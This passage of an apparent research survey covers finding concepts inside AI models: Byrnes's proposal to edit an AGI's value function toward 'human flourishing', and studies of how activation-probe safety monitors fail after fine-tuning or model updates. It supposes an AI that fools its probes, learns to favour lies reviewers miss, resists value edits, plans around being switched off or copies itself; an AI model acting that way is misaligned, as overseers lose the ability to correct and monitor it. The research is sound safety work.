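Even good labels don't determine a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality to steer Llama 2 7B. Braun presented the examples in seven ways and calculated a direction from each using the difference of means. For the same behaviour, these directions differed noticeably but worked about equally well. Some behaviours were hard to steer with any of them, particularly when individual examples pointed in different directions. Braun's explanation is that a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents those behaviours.

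Locating a concept that people can label therefore means finding a usable detector for it. The direction found isn't unique, because it depends on the examples, the method and whether the developer wants to detect the concept or change it. A usable detector still weakens Turner's premise that trained networks are hard to scan for a concept. It doesn't weaken the premise about timing, because every direction in these experiments, including those transferred between models, came from the activations of a model that had already learned the concept.

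## A proposal to find "human flourishing" in an AI and make it valued

In the experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, a model learned a concept first and researchers found a direction for it after that. Steven Byrnes has proposed adding a step in which engineers attach value to the concept so that the AI cares about it, but a genome can't work in this order.

Byrnes published the plan in 2023 and called it mediocre. He saw no strong reason to expect or rule out a good future from it, but it was the least bad plan he knew of.

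The proposal applies to what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that would learn in roughly the way a brain does. No such AI exists yet. One part would learn a model of the world and use it to imagine possible plans. Another part, the value function, would score each thought, and the AI would tend to act on plans with high scores. In people, Byrnes assigns the first job roughly to the cortex and the second to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain.

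Byrnes illustrates the idea with a person who comes to love the moon. After someone they greatly admire tells them the moon is wonderful, they gaze at it, collect moon-themed cards and perhaps volunteer as an astronaut. They would also oppose anyone who planned to blow it up. On Byrnes's account, one change to the value function produces all of this behaviour. People value concepts in this way all the time, even though it makes little logical sense to call the moon good when it is neither an action nor an outcome.

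For an AI, the engineers would take these steps:

1. Train the AI until it has learned the concept "human flourishing", as any system that understands human language presumably would.
2. Find the activations that represent the concept, for example by recording the AI's activity while it watches videos in which people talk about flourishing.
3. Study when those activations occur and what they connect to, to check that they represent the right thing.
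4. Edit the value function so that the concept has an extremely high value, and perhaps set everything else to zero.
5. Limit later changes to the value function.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives more detail on the last step. It suggests letting the AI's other desires keep changing, as long as the installed one can't fade and no other desire becomes about as strong.

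The edit would differ from one AI to another. To make the earlier networks A and B both value trees, an engineer would have to raise the value of the first activation in A and the second in B.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar plan in 2022. Byrnes expects programmers to build beliefs and desires as separate parts, whereas Wentworth expects a single learned structure to contain both. If Wentworth is right, engineers would have to find the AI's current goal inside the network, as well as the concept they want to replace it with.

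### How the edit changes a decision

Byrnes assumes, as a simple model, that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Picturing a moon poster on a wall combines "the moon", "a poster on a wall" and "a white circle on a black background", with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to. In symbols:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of concept i, and wᵢ is its share of the thought. The shares add up to 1.

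Suppose an AI is deciding what to build on an empty site. It gives "profit" a value of 6, "building work" −1 and "human flourishing" 0. The engineers then raise the value of "human flourishing" to 100 and leave the other values unchanged.

| Plan | Share: profit | Share: building work | Share: human flourishing | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 14 |
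| Clinic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 61 |

The casino's value before the edit is 0.7 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4. The edit adds 0.1 × 100 to the casino and 0.6 × 100 to the clinic, so the AI now prefers the clinic. The edit doesn't change its model of the world, so its expectations about the two buildings stay the same. If the engineers had also set the other values to zero, the casino would score 10 and the clinic 60.

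A plain weighted average gives the wrong answer for threats. The thought of demolishing the clinic and ruining its patients' lives also contains the concept "human flourishing", so the formula would score it positively. Byrnes suggested that people imagine such an event in two moments, first with the valued thing and then without it, and that the brain responds to the change. If the share of "human flourishing" falls from 0.6 to 0, its contribution falls by 60. This resembles temporal-difference learning, a method of training an AI on changes in predicted reward, but Byrnes was unsure of the details. The plan therefore requires the AI to combine its concepts in the right way, as well as put the right value on the right concept.

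Setting everything else to zero also means that recharging the battery has no value in itself, so the AI might neglect it. Byrnes replies that the AI could think of recharging as part of a larger plan. If "human flourishing" makes up 0.2 of the thought "recharge, then run the clinic", the thought scores 20. An AI that could foresee everything could manage this way, but Byrnes doubts that a real one could. People seem to attach some value directly to useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, once those habits have helped with something they care about. Byrnes would let the AI do the same while its old values gradually faded.

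The AI might then come to care more about its habits than about flourishing, since nothing in its code would mark which of the two was the final goal. Byrnes answers that a habit should get less value than the goal it serves. That gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will favor the goal over the habit when it reflects on what it wants.

### What researchers have tried on real models

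There is some evidence for the weighted average in reward models, which are networks trained to score an AI's answers, usually to match human preferences. A reward model's score is typically a weighted sum of its last activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, compares the direction for a concept with the direction that determines the score. In the reward model Skywork, the direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.340 with the score's direction. Adding the agreement direction to the model's activations raised the score in proportion to the amount added, as the simple formula predicts.

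However, Skywork penalises flattery. *reward-lens* interprets the two results together as a preference for agreement when agreement is correct. So a model can give opposite values to two closely related concepts, and an engineer who picked the wrong one could get the reverse of the intended effect. The straight line is modest support for Byrnes's assumption, because it comes from one concept in a model whose last step is a weighted sum anyway, and the model scores finished answers instead of planning its own actions.

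*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closer to attaching value to a concept. It fits simple probes to labelled data, then uses their scores as the reward for training a second model, the student, to make factually correct claims. The located concept therefore affects what the student learns to do. But the method changes the student through many rounds of training, whereas Byrnes would edit the value function directly. During that training, the student could also learn to fool the probes, a possibility that other experiments have tested.

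| Step | Evidence from real models | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the concept | Language models learn to represent sentiment and truthfulness | Whether an AI's concept of human flourishing would be good enough |
| Find it | Probes and steering directions work for several concepts | Whether the methods carry over to a brain-like AGI |
| Check it | Tests in new contexts have exposed some mislabelled directions | Whether any set of checks would be enough for a powerful AI |
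| Attach value | Steering shifts a model's preferences, and probe scores can serve as rewards | Whether a direct edit would give an AI a lasting goal |
| Preserve the value | A feature reader fitted early in training failed on a later checkpoint | Whether limiting changes to the value function would preserve the concept's meaning |

The whole sequence remains conjecture, since nobody has built the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind.

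### Words, things and sincere intentions

The engineers might find the wrong concept. If they look for activations that occur when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the representation of a person saying those words. In the building example, a plan to print the phrase on every wall might give that representation a share of 0.9. The plan would then score about 90, well above the clinic.

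Byrnes accepts that this could happen and relies on the checking step to prevent it. The AI would also have to understand that the real world is real and videos are not. That might require some training in a robot body, which could put its developer behind less careful competitors.

The experiments with Gemma show how hard the checking could be. Researchers had to try unusual conversations before they noticed that their truth direction might be mislabelled. Byrnes's engineers would have to think of the equivalent tests for flourishing.

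Even with the right concept, an AI might change its own beliefs so that it saw flourishing everywhere. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't want to. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to destroy it won't make themselves believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. They judge the idea of deceiving themselves by their present values, and it wouldn't protect the real moon.

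A commenter objected that people fool themselves like this all the time, such as bodybuilders who inject oil to make their muscles look bigger. The commenter argued that someone whose whole idea of the moon is a white circle will be satisfied by protecting the paper circle. Byrnes replied that a bodybuilder may simply want large arms, whereas a programmer who attaches value to the wrong concept has failed at what they intended. Both points seem right. An AI's present values may stop it from deceiving itself, but it will protect whichever concept the engineers actually found.

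Labelling is harder still for the concept "I am being helpful and open to correction". The engineers would have to record the AI's activations while it was being sincerely helpful. They can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere, because an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem, and it is one reason he chose "human flourishing", which an AI can learn about by watching people.

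Videos don't solve the problem for a trait such as honesty. If engineers label scenes in which Alice deceives Bob, the AI may learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would welcome an AI that disliked being deceptive, but would want to shut down one that disliked people being deceptive. Such an AI would have a reason to control what people do.

Byrnes suggests two possible solutions. Engineers might find out how the AI represents itself and use that to turn a concept about other people into one about the AI. Or they might learn from human social instincts, which seem to do something similar when a person whose friends all wear green lipstick starts to want some too. Without either solution, they would have to let the AI act and label what it does. That could be dangerous, and the labels would mark only the lies that people caught.

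The same difficulty affects the probes described earlier, because a model may represent a scripted lie differently from an intention to deceive.

The need for clear examples also rules out some more ambitious goals. One is "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Byrnes said he couldn't tell whether any particular scenario was a good match for it. An AI that learned the phrase from philosophical essays might mainly associate it with those essays.

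### When to make the edit

The engineers can't attach value to a concept before the AI has learned it. If they wait too long, the AI may be able to stop them, and it may want to. Byrnes compares the AI to someone leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. They would refuse, because taking the drug would harm the campaign. An AI with goals about the distant future would have a similar reason to protect its goals from editing.

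The edit therefore has to happen after the AI understands human flourishing and before it is both willing and able to hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. In 2023, Byrnes proposed training the AI as though capability were the only aim and hoping that it would understand flourishing long before it could resist. Engineers could isolate the AI from other computers during this period. They could also begin with a passive stage in which it learns to predict what it sees but takes no actions.

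Language models make the first half of this plausible, because they learn a great deal about people from predicting text. Nobody knows how long the gap would last in a brain-like AGI. An early edit would also have a drawback, since a young AI's concept of flourishing might be crude and would probably change more afterwards.

Trial and error may not be enough to find the right moment. AI developers normally train a system, see what goes wrong, switch it off and try again. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes's summary of changes to the series that explains his view of the brain, argues that this will stop working once an AI is good enough at planning. Such an AI would plan around being switched off, and could behave well until its developers could no longer intervene.

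The right moment might also vary between training runs. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers an AI that locks in some of its own desires. The desires it keeps would depend on what it happened to want first, which in turn would depend on its training environment and perhaps even its random seed. Engineers who found a good moment in one run would have to check again in the next.

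If the edit succeeds, the AI's resistance to change becomes useful, because the AI will try to protect the value the engineers installed. An imprinted chick similarly avoids unfamiliar objects, but its preferences can still change later, and Byrnes has become more doubtful that early influences on an AI would last. In the 2026 revision, he compares an AI's developers to parents whose child grows up and moves to a distant city. The developers control the AI's "childhood environment", but after long enough in the real world it will settle on whatever suits its reward function and surroundings. This is a serious problem for a single early edit unless the engineers also restrict what the value function can learn afterwards.

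### When the concept splits

"Human flourishing" is a bundle of associations, such as health, freedom and friendship, that usually go together in familiar situations. They can stop going together as the AI learns more or considers plans that no one has tried.

Suppose that in the examples used to find the concept, health and freedom are both 1 in good situations and both 0 in bad ones. A readout that uses only health fits these examples perfectly, as does one that uses only freedom or one that averages the two. If the AI then thinks of a plan that would raise health to 3 and lower freedom to −1, these readouts give it scores of 3, −1 and 1, and the original labels don't determine which is right.

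In 2023 Byrnes had no solution to this and said the plan was to hope for the best. He has since become more pessimistic, partly because he thinks it is an illusion that the concept of human flourishing extends naturally to new cases. It seems to because people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own feelings about whether it would be good. An AI with only a learned bundle of associations couldn't consult those feelings, so it might make mistakes that people would find obvious.

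One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about flourishing in science-fiction scenarios. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't really new to the models. A more optimistic commenter argued that Claude can already reason carefully about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions it picked up in training, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. If that is right, an AI wouldn't need human instincts to extend the concept sensibly. But the proposal requires more than answering questions well, because the AI would search for the plans that score highest, and these are likely to include cases where the concept works badly.

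Byrnes has considered having the AI detect when its concept is breaking down, perhaps by noticing that different measures of the same goal suddenly disagree. It could then reject any plan it was unsure about. But it might reject every plan, and its developers would be tempted to make it less cautious until it became useful. The AI could instead ask people what they meant, but its desire to ask would depend on another learned concept, which could also break down, for instance if its supervisor were drunk.

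By December 2025, Byrnes was mainly concerned that the plan fits badly with an AI that keeps learning (*My AGI safety research*, 2025). He was also uneasy about creating motives so unlike those of any person or animal.

### Three ways to label human emotions

Byrnes's other approach is to give an AI something like human social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) explores two of them. With "sympathy reward", the AI gets a reward when it thinks that someone it likes is feeling good. With "approval reward", it gets a reward when it thinks that such a person feels good about the AI. Compassion and a concern for honesty might then develop through learning, as they do in many people.

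This approach still requires locating the AI's concepts of other people's feelings. The programmers write the reward function before the AI learns anything about people, but the function has to respond when the AI thinks about someone's pleasure or distress. Some part of the learned model therefore needs a label that the reward function can use. Byrnes compares three ways to provide one.

The programmers could copy the brain's method. The AI would have human-like emotions and learn to recognise them, and innate signals would label the concepts as they formed. The AI would then apply the same concepts to other people, much as Byrnes thinks humans do.

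The programmers could use interpretability instead. The AI would watch people, perhaps in many videos, and form concepts of emotions because these help it predict what people will do. The programmers would then look inside the AI and label those concepts.

Or they could build the concepts by hand, as evolutionary psychologists think the genome does. Byrnes suspects this doesn't make sense. Writing a list of emotions is easy, but the AI also has to learn from experience how grief or pride relates to faces, voices and countless situations.

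Byrnes leans tentatively towards interpretability. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, which doesn't exist yet. He is unsure whether an AI could develop the right kind of pride in being honest without feeling human-like emotions. If it couldn't, that would count in favour of copying the brain.

Interpretability has its own limits. The 2026 revision of Byrnes's series warns that some learned knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. An AI may also have millions of concepts, which would take too long to study one at a time. These objections are stronger against a plan to understand everything in an AI than against one that needs labels for a few emotions. But even a few labels have to be checked and updated if the AI keeps learning, and a company that repeatedly pauses its AI to do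 this might lose to a competitor that doesn't.

### The updating dilemma

Suppose human reviewers label an AI's statements as honest or dishonest, and the AI learns an immediate positive or negative reaction to each kind. The developers then have to decide whether these reactions should keep learning from new labels. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma.

If the reactions keep learning, they will also learn the reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers who miss one lie in ten will label those lies honest, and the AI may come to feel positively about lies that nobody catches. A capable AI could then look for more of them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone aims for it. New technology makes the problem worse by creating situations where the labels no longer match what the developers intended.

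If the reactions stop learning, the AI's concepts will keep changing without them. Further training might move a concept's location. If it turns the direction for honesty by 60 degrees, a fixed readout recovers only half of the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Engineers could correct that by refitting the readout, provided the old examples still showed the intended meaning. A change in a concept's meaning is harder to fix. If honesty splits into several ideas, as flourishing did in the example of health and freedom, the old examples don't show which one to keep.

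People face the same choice, and Byrnes points out that they would face it even if AGI were impossible. Someone who adjusts their idea of honesty whenever a friend gets upset may learn to avoid getting caught, but someone who fixes it in childhood may have no clear view on whether it is honest to send a condolence letter that an AI wrote. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about values in general. A society can't make moral progress if it locks in its present values, but if it leaves them open, it can't know what it will want after centuries of change.

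The dilemma applies to any AI that continues to learn while its developers want it to keep a particular value. A deployed model with fixed weights avoids part of it, because its concepts don't change between conversations. But it may still encounter situations its labels never covered.

Human compassion may offer a partial solution. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for thoughts about other people, which updates only when innate cues such as a face or voice show that somebody is there. The detector still responds to such thoughts at other times. A person can therefore get away with harming a distant stranger without gradually learning that strangers don't matter. Developers could try something similar by updating an AI's reactions only when they trust the labels.

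Selective learning can also preserve mistakes. If just thinking about a spider causes fear, that fear can keep reinforcing itself through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma hard to accept, but in 2026 he mostly favours letting the updates continue, because people already live this way. The 2023 plan instead depended on protecting one installed value from later learning. He hopes that an AI with good values would use foresight to preserve the ones that matter most to it. He would also have it study the risks of more advanced AI and discuss the options with people before anyone used it to develop radically new technology. That would postpone some of the situations in which labels fail, but Byrnes warns that careful philosophical thinking could change an AI's concepts even if the outside world stayed the same.

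## Whether probes survive model updates

Byrnes's updating dilemma is about an AI that never stops learning, but most deployed models change in steps. A developer may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it on a customer's examples, or replace it with a new release. A probe that stays the same through these updates is like an inborn circuit in a brain that keeps learning.

McCann's feature reader failed between two checkpoints of one training run, but those were 140,000 steps apart. Developers usually make much smaller changes to a finished model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes keep working after such changes.

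### Compression and fine-tuning

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer digits. A 4-bit format, for instance, has only 16 possible values, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The aim is a model that needs less memory but gives nearly the same outputs.

Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces adapters like the ones that companies train for individual customers. For each matrix of weights W that it modifies, LoRA uses

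W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are the two thin matrices that make up the adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the setting Duan used, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. The adapter can then change the matrix's output along only 16 directions, but these may overlap with the direction a probe reads.

Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. They predicted whether a prompt was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether it described a high-stakes situation, and whether a prompt that sounded unsafe really was (the "refusal" probe). The probes used activations from a prompt's last token at six layers. Duan trained each probe five times on different samples of the examples, then applied it unchanged to updated versions of the model.

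Five of the twelve kinds of update were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes: one for following general instructions, one for safety, and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those same LoRA adapters into the original weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. Three of the quantized versions didn't exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned tests.

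Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85, for example, means the probe puts 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order instead of 10 percent. Duan counted a probe as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
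| Other quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization did little harm, perhaps because a method that preserves a model's outputs tends to preserve its activations too. There is similar evidence for pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned versions as autoencoders trained on those versions.

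Fine-tuning did much more damage. Merging the adapter or keeping it separate made almost no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the model runs. QLoRA had the worst results, even though 4-bit quantization alone did fairly little harm. However, Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training, so the comparison isn't quite even. The 2,520 tests also overlap a great deal, because they come from two models and repeated versions of the same probes. This makes them weaker evidence about other models than their number suggests.

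The property mattered as well. The next table combines all the updates, including quantization.

| Property | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

Probes for personal information account for 179 of the 231 unusable results. A typical one had to lose only about 0.15 to fall below 0.70, compared with 0.29 for a refusal probe, but this doesn't explain why they also had the most large drops. Duan suggests that a property such as the presence of a phone number is narrow and rather superficial, so fine-tuning can easily displace it. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models on text containing personal information. But refusal probes stayed fairly accurate even after safety training, so training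 a behaviour doesn't necessarily disturb the probe for it.

Even such light training can disturb a probe. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Their average cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.96 at the three layers tested. But when Chopra passed both sets of activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the resulting lists of features fell as low as 0.557.

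A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which allows a sideways change more than a quarter as long as the activation vector. That is large enough to shift a concept that makes up only a small part of the vector. The autoencoder probably exaggerates the change, though, because it sets a feature to zero whenever the feature's activity falls below a threshold.

### Moving the signal back

When a probe goes stale, the update may have erased the signal or moved it elsewhere. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so the signal had mostly moved.

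Refitting a probe this way requires labelled examples. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. The engineer runs both versions of the model on the same prompts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and lets the old probe read the result:

score = h(Aφ′(x))

Here φ′(x) is the updated model's activations for prompt x, A is the map, and h is the old probe.

Suppose the layer has two activations and the update rotates every point by about 53 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The old probe returns the first activation. Before the update, a harmful prompt is at (5, 5) and a harmless one is at (0, 0), so they score 5 and 0. After the update, the harmful prompt is at (−1, 7) and scores −1. The harmless prompt stays at (0, 0) and still scores 0, so it now scores higher than the harmful one.

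The engineer now runs two ordinary prompts through both versions. The first is at (5, 0) in the old version and (3, 4) in the new one. The second is at (0, 5) in the old version and (−4, 3) in the new one. Only one linear map takes both new points back to the old ones:

(x, y) → (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y)

This map takes the harmful prompt from (−1, 7) back to (5, 5), and the old probe scores it 5 again.

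The two ordinary prompts didn't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, because the old probe already contains the information from the original labels. But the engineer did need both versions of the model, because the point (3, 4) alone doesn't show where the same prompt used to be. Duan tested whether the pairs had to match by pairing each old activation with the new activation for a different prompt. Maps fitted on these mismatched pairs made the probes much worse.

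The main test of this repair covered 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe still worked well enough to leave alone, and the map repaired all of the other 111. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or got back above 0.70. Results were often better than that. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best maps brought them back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

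Duan's models are small by current standards, and the high-stakes probe used artificial prompts built from templates. The overall pattern is the same without that probe, with large drops in 2.5 percent of tests after quantization and in 48 to 59 percent after fine-tuning. Duan doesn't identify which directions moved inside the models, or why.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

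AUC measures only how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, but a deployed probe also needs a threshold. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 5, 6 and 7, and the probe flags scores of 4 or higher. If an update raises every score by 2, the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags two of the harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real releases. They set probes that detect harmful prompts to flag about 1 percent of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public version, such as Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 3. In 18 tests, no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10. When the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.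 When one chat version of Mistral replaced another, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

The steady AUCs are hard to reconcile with Duan's results. Duan's harmfulness probes had large drops in at least half of the tests after fine-tuning, while none of Shire and Kim's did, even though many of their updates involved much more training. The design of the probes probably explains part of the difference. Shire and Kim averaged the activations over many tokens, trained each probe on 3,200 examples instead of about 600, and used each probe only at the layer where it had worked best on the old model. Duan's figures include layers that a developer might never have chosen. If probe design does matter in this way, a carefully built probe may be less fragile than Duan's percentages suggest, at least in how it ranks prompts.

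The developer can easily reset the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new version and picking the score that 1 percent of them exceed. This needs no new labels and returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine tests of the first group, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version.

Realignment alone was less reliable. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map. Both kept the AUC high, but the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map and in 13 with a rotation. They also cite a study that followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through several stages of training, in which similar maps closed much of the gap but sometimes made a probe worse. Duan's perfect record may therefore not extend to heavier updates, and a developer who uses a map would still have to check the threshold.

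### Drifting smells in the mouse brain

Brains change in a comparable way during an animal's life, even when its behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The neurons were in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Every eight days, the mice smelled the same four or eight odours, seven times each.

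Only 2.8 percent of the neurons kept stable responses. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, in effect a probe, to identify odours from the neurons' activity just after the first sniff. Its accuracy was 74 percent on the first day but only 33 percent on day 32, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The mice hadn't forgotten the smells. In a related experiment, they learned that one odour came with an electric shock, and they kept trying to escape that odour throughout the recordings, while its representation turned by about 1.2 degrees a day, roughly as fast as those of neutral odours. Smelling an odour every day slowed its drift by more than half, but the drift sped up again when daily exposure stopped.

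Duan's kind of map might not fully repair the mouse classifier, because a rotation leaves the similarities between odours unchanged, but in these recordings they changed too. However, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation*, point out that a pure rotation of a whole population's activity can look like a distortion when researchers record only some of the neurons.

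Zheng and colleagues found something closer to a rotation in the olfactory bulb, which passes signals from the nose to the piriform cortex. The plane containing the responses to two odours tilted over several days. A classifier for two very similar odours was 71 percent accurate when trained and tested on the same day, but only 56 percent accurate when training and testing were six days apart. Guessing would score 50 percent. Yet when mice smelled a series of eight mixtures of the same two chemicals, the responses stayed in much the same order. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses, so it isn't settled how much the bulb drifts.

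A mouse must have some way to keep recognising a smell. The olfactory bulb sends signals to several areas besides the piriform cortex, and Schoonover and colleagues suggest that a slower-learning area could combine input from the bulb and the piriform cortex and store the lasting memory. If the bulb is fairly stable, it could serve the same role as the shared layers in McCann's bracket experiment, which held one direction in place across networks.

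The readout might also adjust as the neurons change. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice running through a virtual maze. A linear readout of a mouse's position, fitted on one day to at most a few hundred neurons, became less accurate on other days. But changing its weights by about 12 to 25 percent per session would have been enough to keep it accurate. A simple learning rule could make these changes if it received an error signal based on the mouse's true position.

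An animal often has no such signal. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a readout that adapts without one. It combines an estimate of what each neuron responded to the day before with a record of which neurons now fire at the same time. If a neuron that used to fire with the "left turn" neurons starts firing with the "right turn" ones, it has probably changed its role. Because the readout receives only neural activity, it can't easily distinguish a change in the neurons from a change in what the animal is experiencing.

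This worked better in the simulation when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because a big jump stands out from the noise. Recordings from two areas of mouse cortex contain such jumps. Micou and O'Leary present the method as a best case, not as a description of what brains do. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* simulates a cruder method, in which a single readout neuron strengthens its connections to neurons active at the same time as itself. The readout neuron can follow a drifting group of neurons, but less accurately as the drift gets faster.

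Adjustment may also be unnecessary. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that much of the drift comes from changes in how easily neurons fire, while the connections between them stay the same. In their simulations, a readout fitted to one day's conditions did badly on others, but one fitted across many days stayed close to the best possible. The evidence from mice is mixed. Rule and colleagues found that a readout fitted to several days at once worked reasonably well, though not as well as a new one fitted each day. In the piriform cortex, training the classifier on several earlier days didn't make it any better on later ones.

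Duan's repair is simple because a developer can keep the old weights and run both versions on the same prompts in one afternoon. None of these mechanisms has that advantage. When a mouse smells an orange again, it can't use last month's piriform cortex to reproduce its earlier response, which survives only in whatever lasting changes it left behind. A scientist who recorded the same neurons on both occasions could fit a map between the two sets of responses, but the animal's own circuits have no such recording.

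### Finding a concept again in a new model

An updated model starts from the previous version's weights. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, and its architecture and training data are often different too, so it is more like a new individual than the same individual at a later age.

The old probe may not have the right number of inputs for the new model, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The developer then has to find the concept again, but can reuse the labelled prompts because they are only text. The examples used to train the probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash could train one for its successor, as long as the developer ran the new model on each of them. The developer would also have to set a new threshold and repeat the tests for unusual conversations.

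Labels that depend on a model's own behaviour are harder to reuse. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" label, for instance, marked the questions a particular model failed to answer correctly, and a better model would fail on different ones.

If new labels would be expensive, the developer can fit a map between the old model and the new one. Sadeghi and Becker used such maps to move probes between different companies' models with fairly small losses. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved several kinds of tool between separately trained models of different sizes. They jointly fitted two linear maps, one from the small model to the large one and one back, and penalized round trips that didn't return the original activations.

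They then applied a probe trained on the 70-million-weight version of Pythia to converted activations from the 160-million-weight version. Averaged over eight tasks, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering transferred less reliably. A direction that makes a model answer in another language transferred almost perfectly from the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-weight one for some languages, but hardly worked for others.

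Transfer saves more computation when the tool takes more to train than a probe does. A sparse autoencoder moved to a larger model did worse than one trained there, partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions and so cover only part of the larger space. But on Pythia, starting training from the transferred autoencoder instead of random values cut the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30 to 50 percent, even after counting the computation used for the maps.

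These conditions are favourable because the models in each pair belong to the same family and Chen and colleagues chose pairs with shared training data. A developer whose new model has a different architecture and newer data should expect larger losses, and would still need some labelled examples to measure them.

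## Models that share their starting weights

Many new models start as copies of a trained model instead of from random weights. Unlike a child, who inherits none of its parents' learned synapses, a copied model starts with everything the original had learned. A concept's location in the original may therefore still help researchers find it in the copy after the two have been trained differently.

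### Passing on a preference through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that when a "student" model and a "teacher" model share starting weights, the student can pick up a preference from the teacher by training on text that has nothing to do with that preference. They called this effect subliminal learning.

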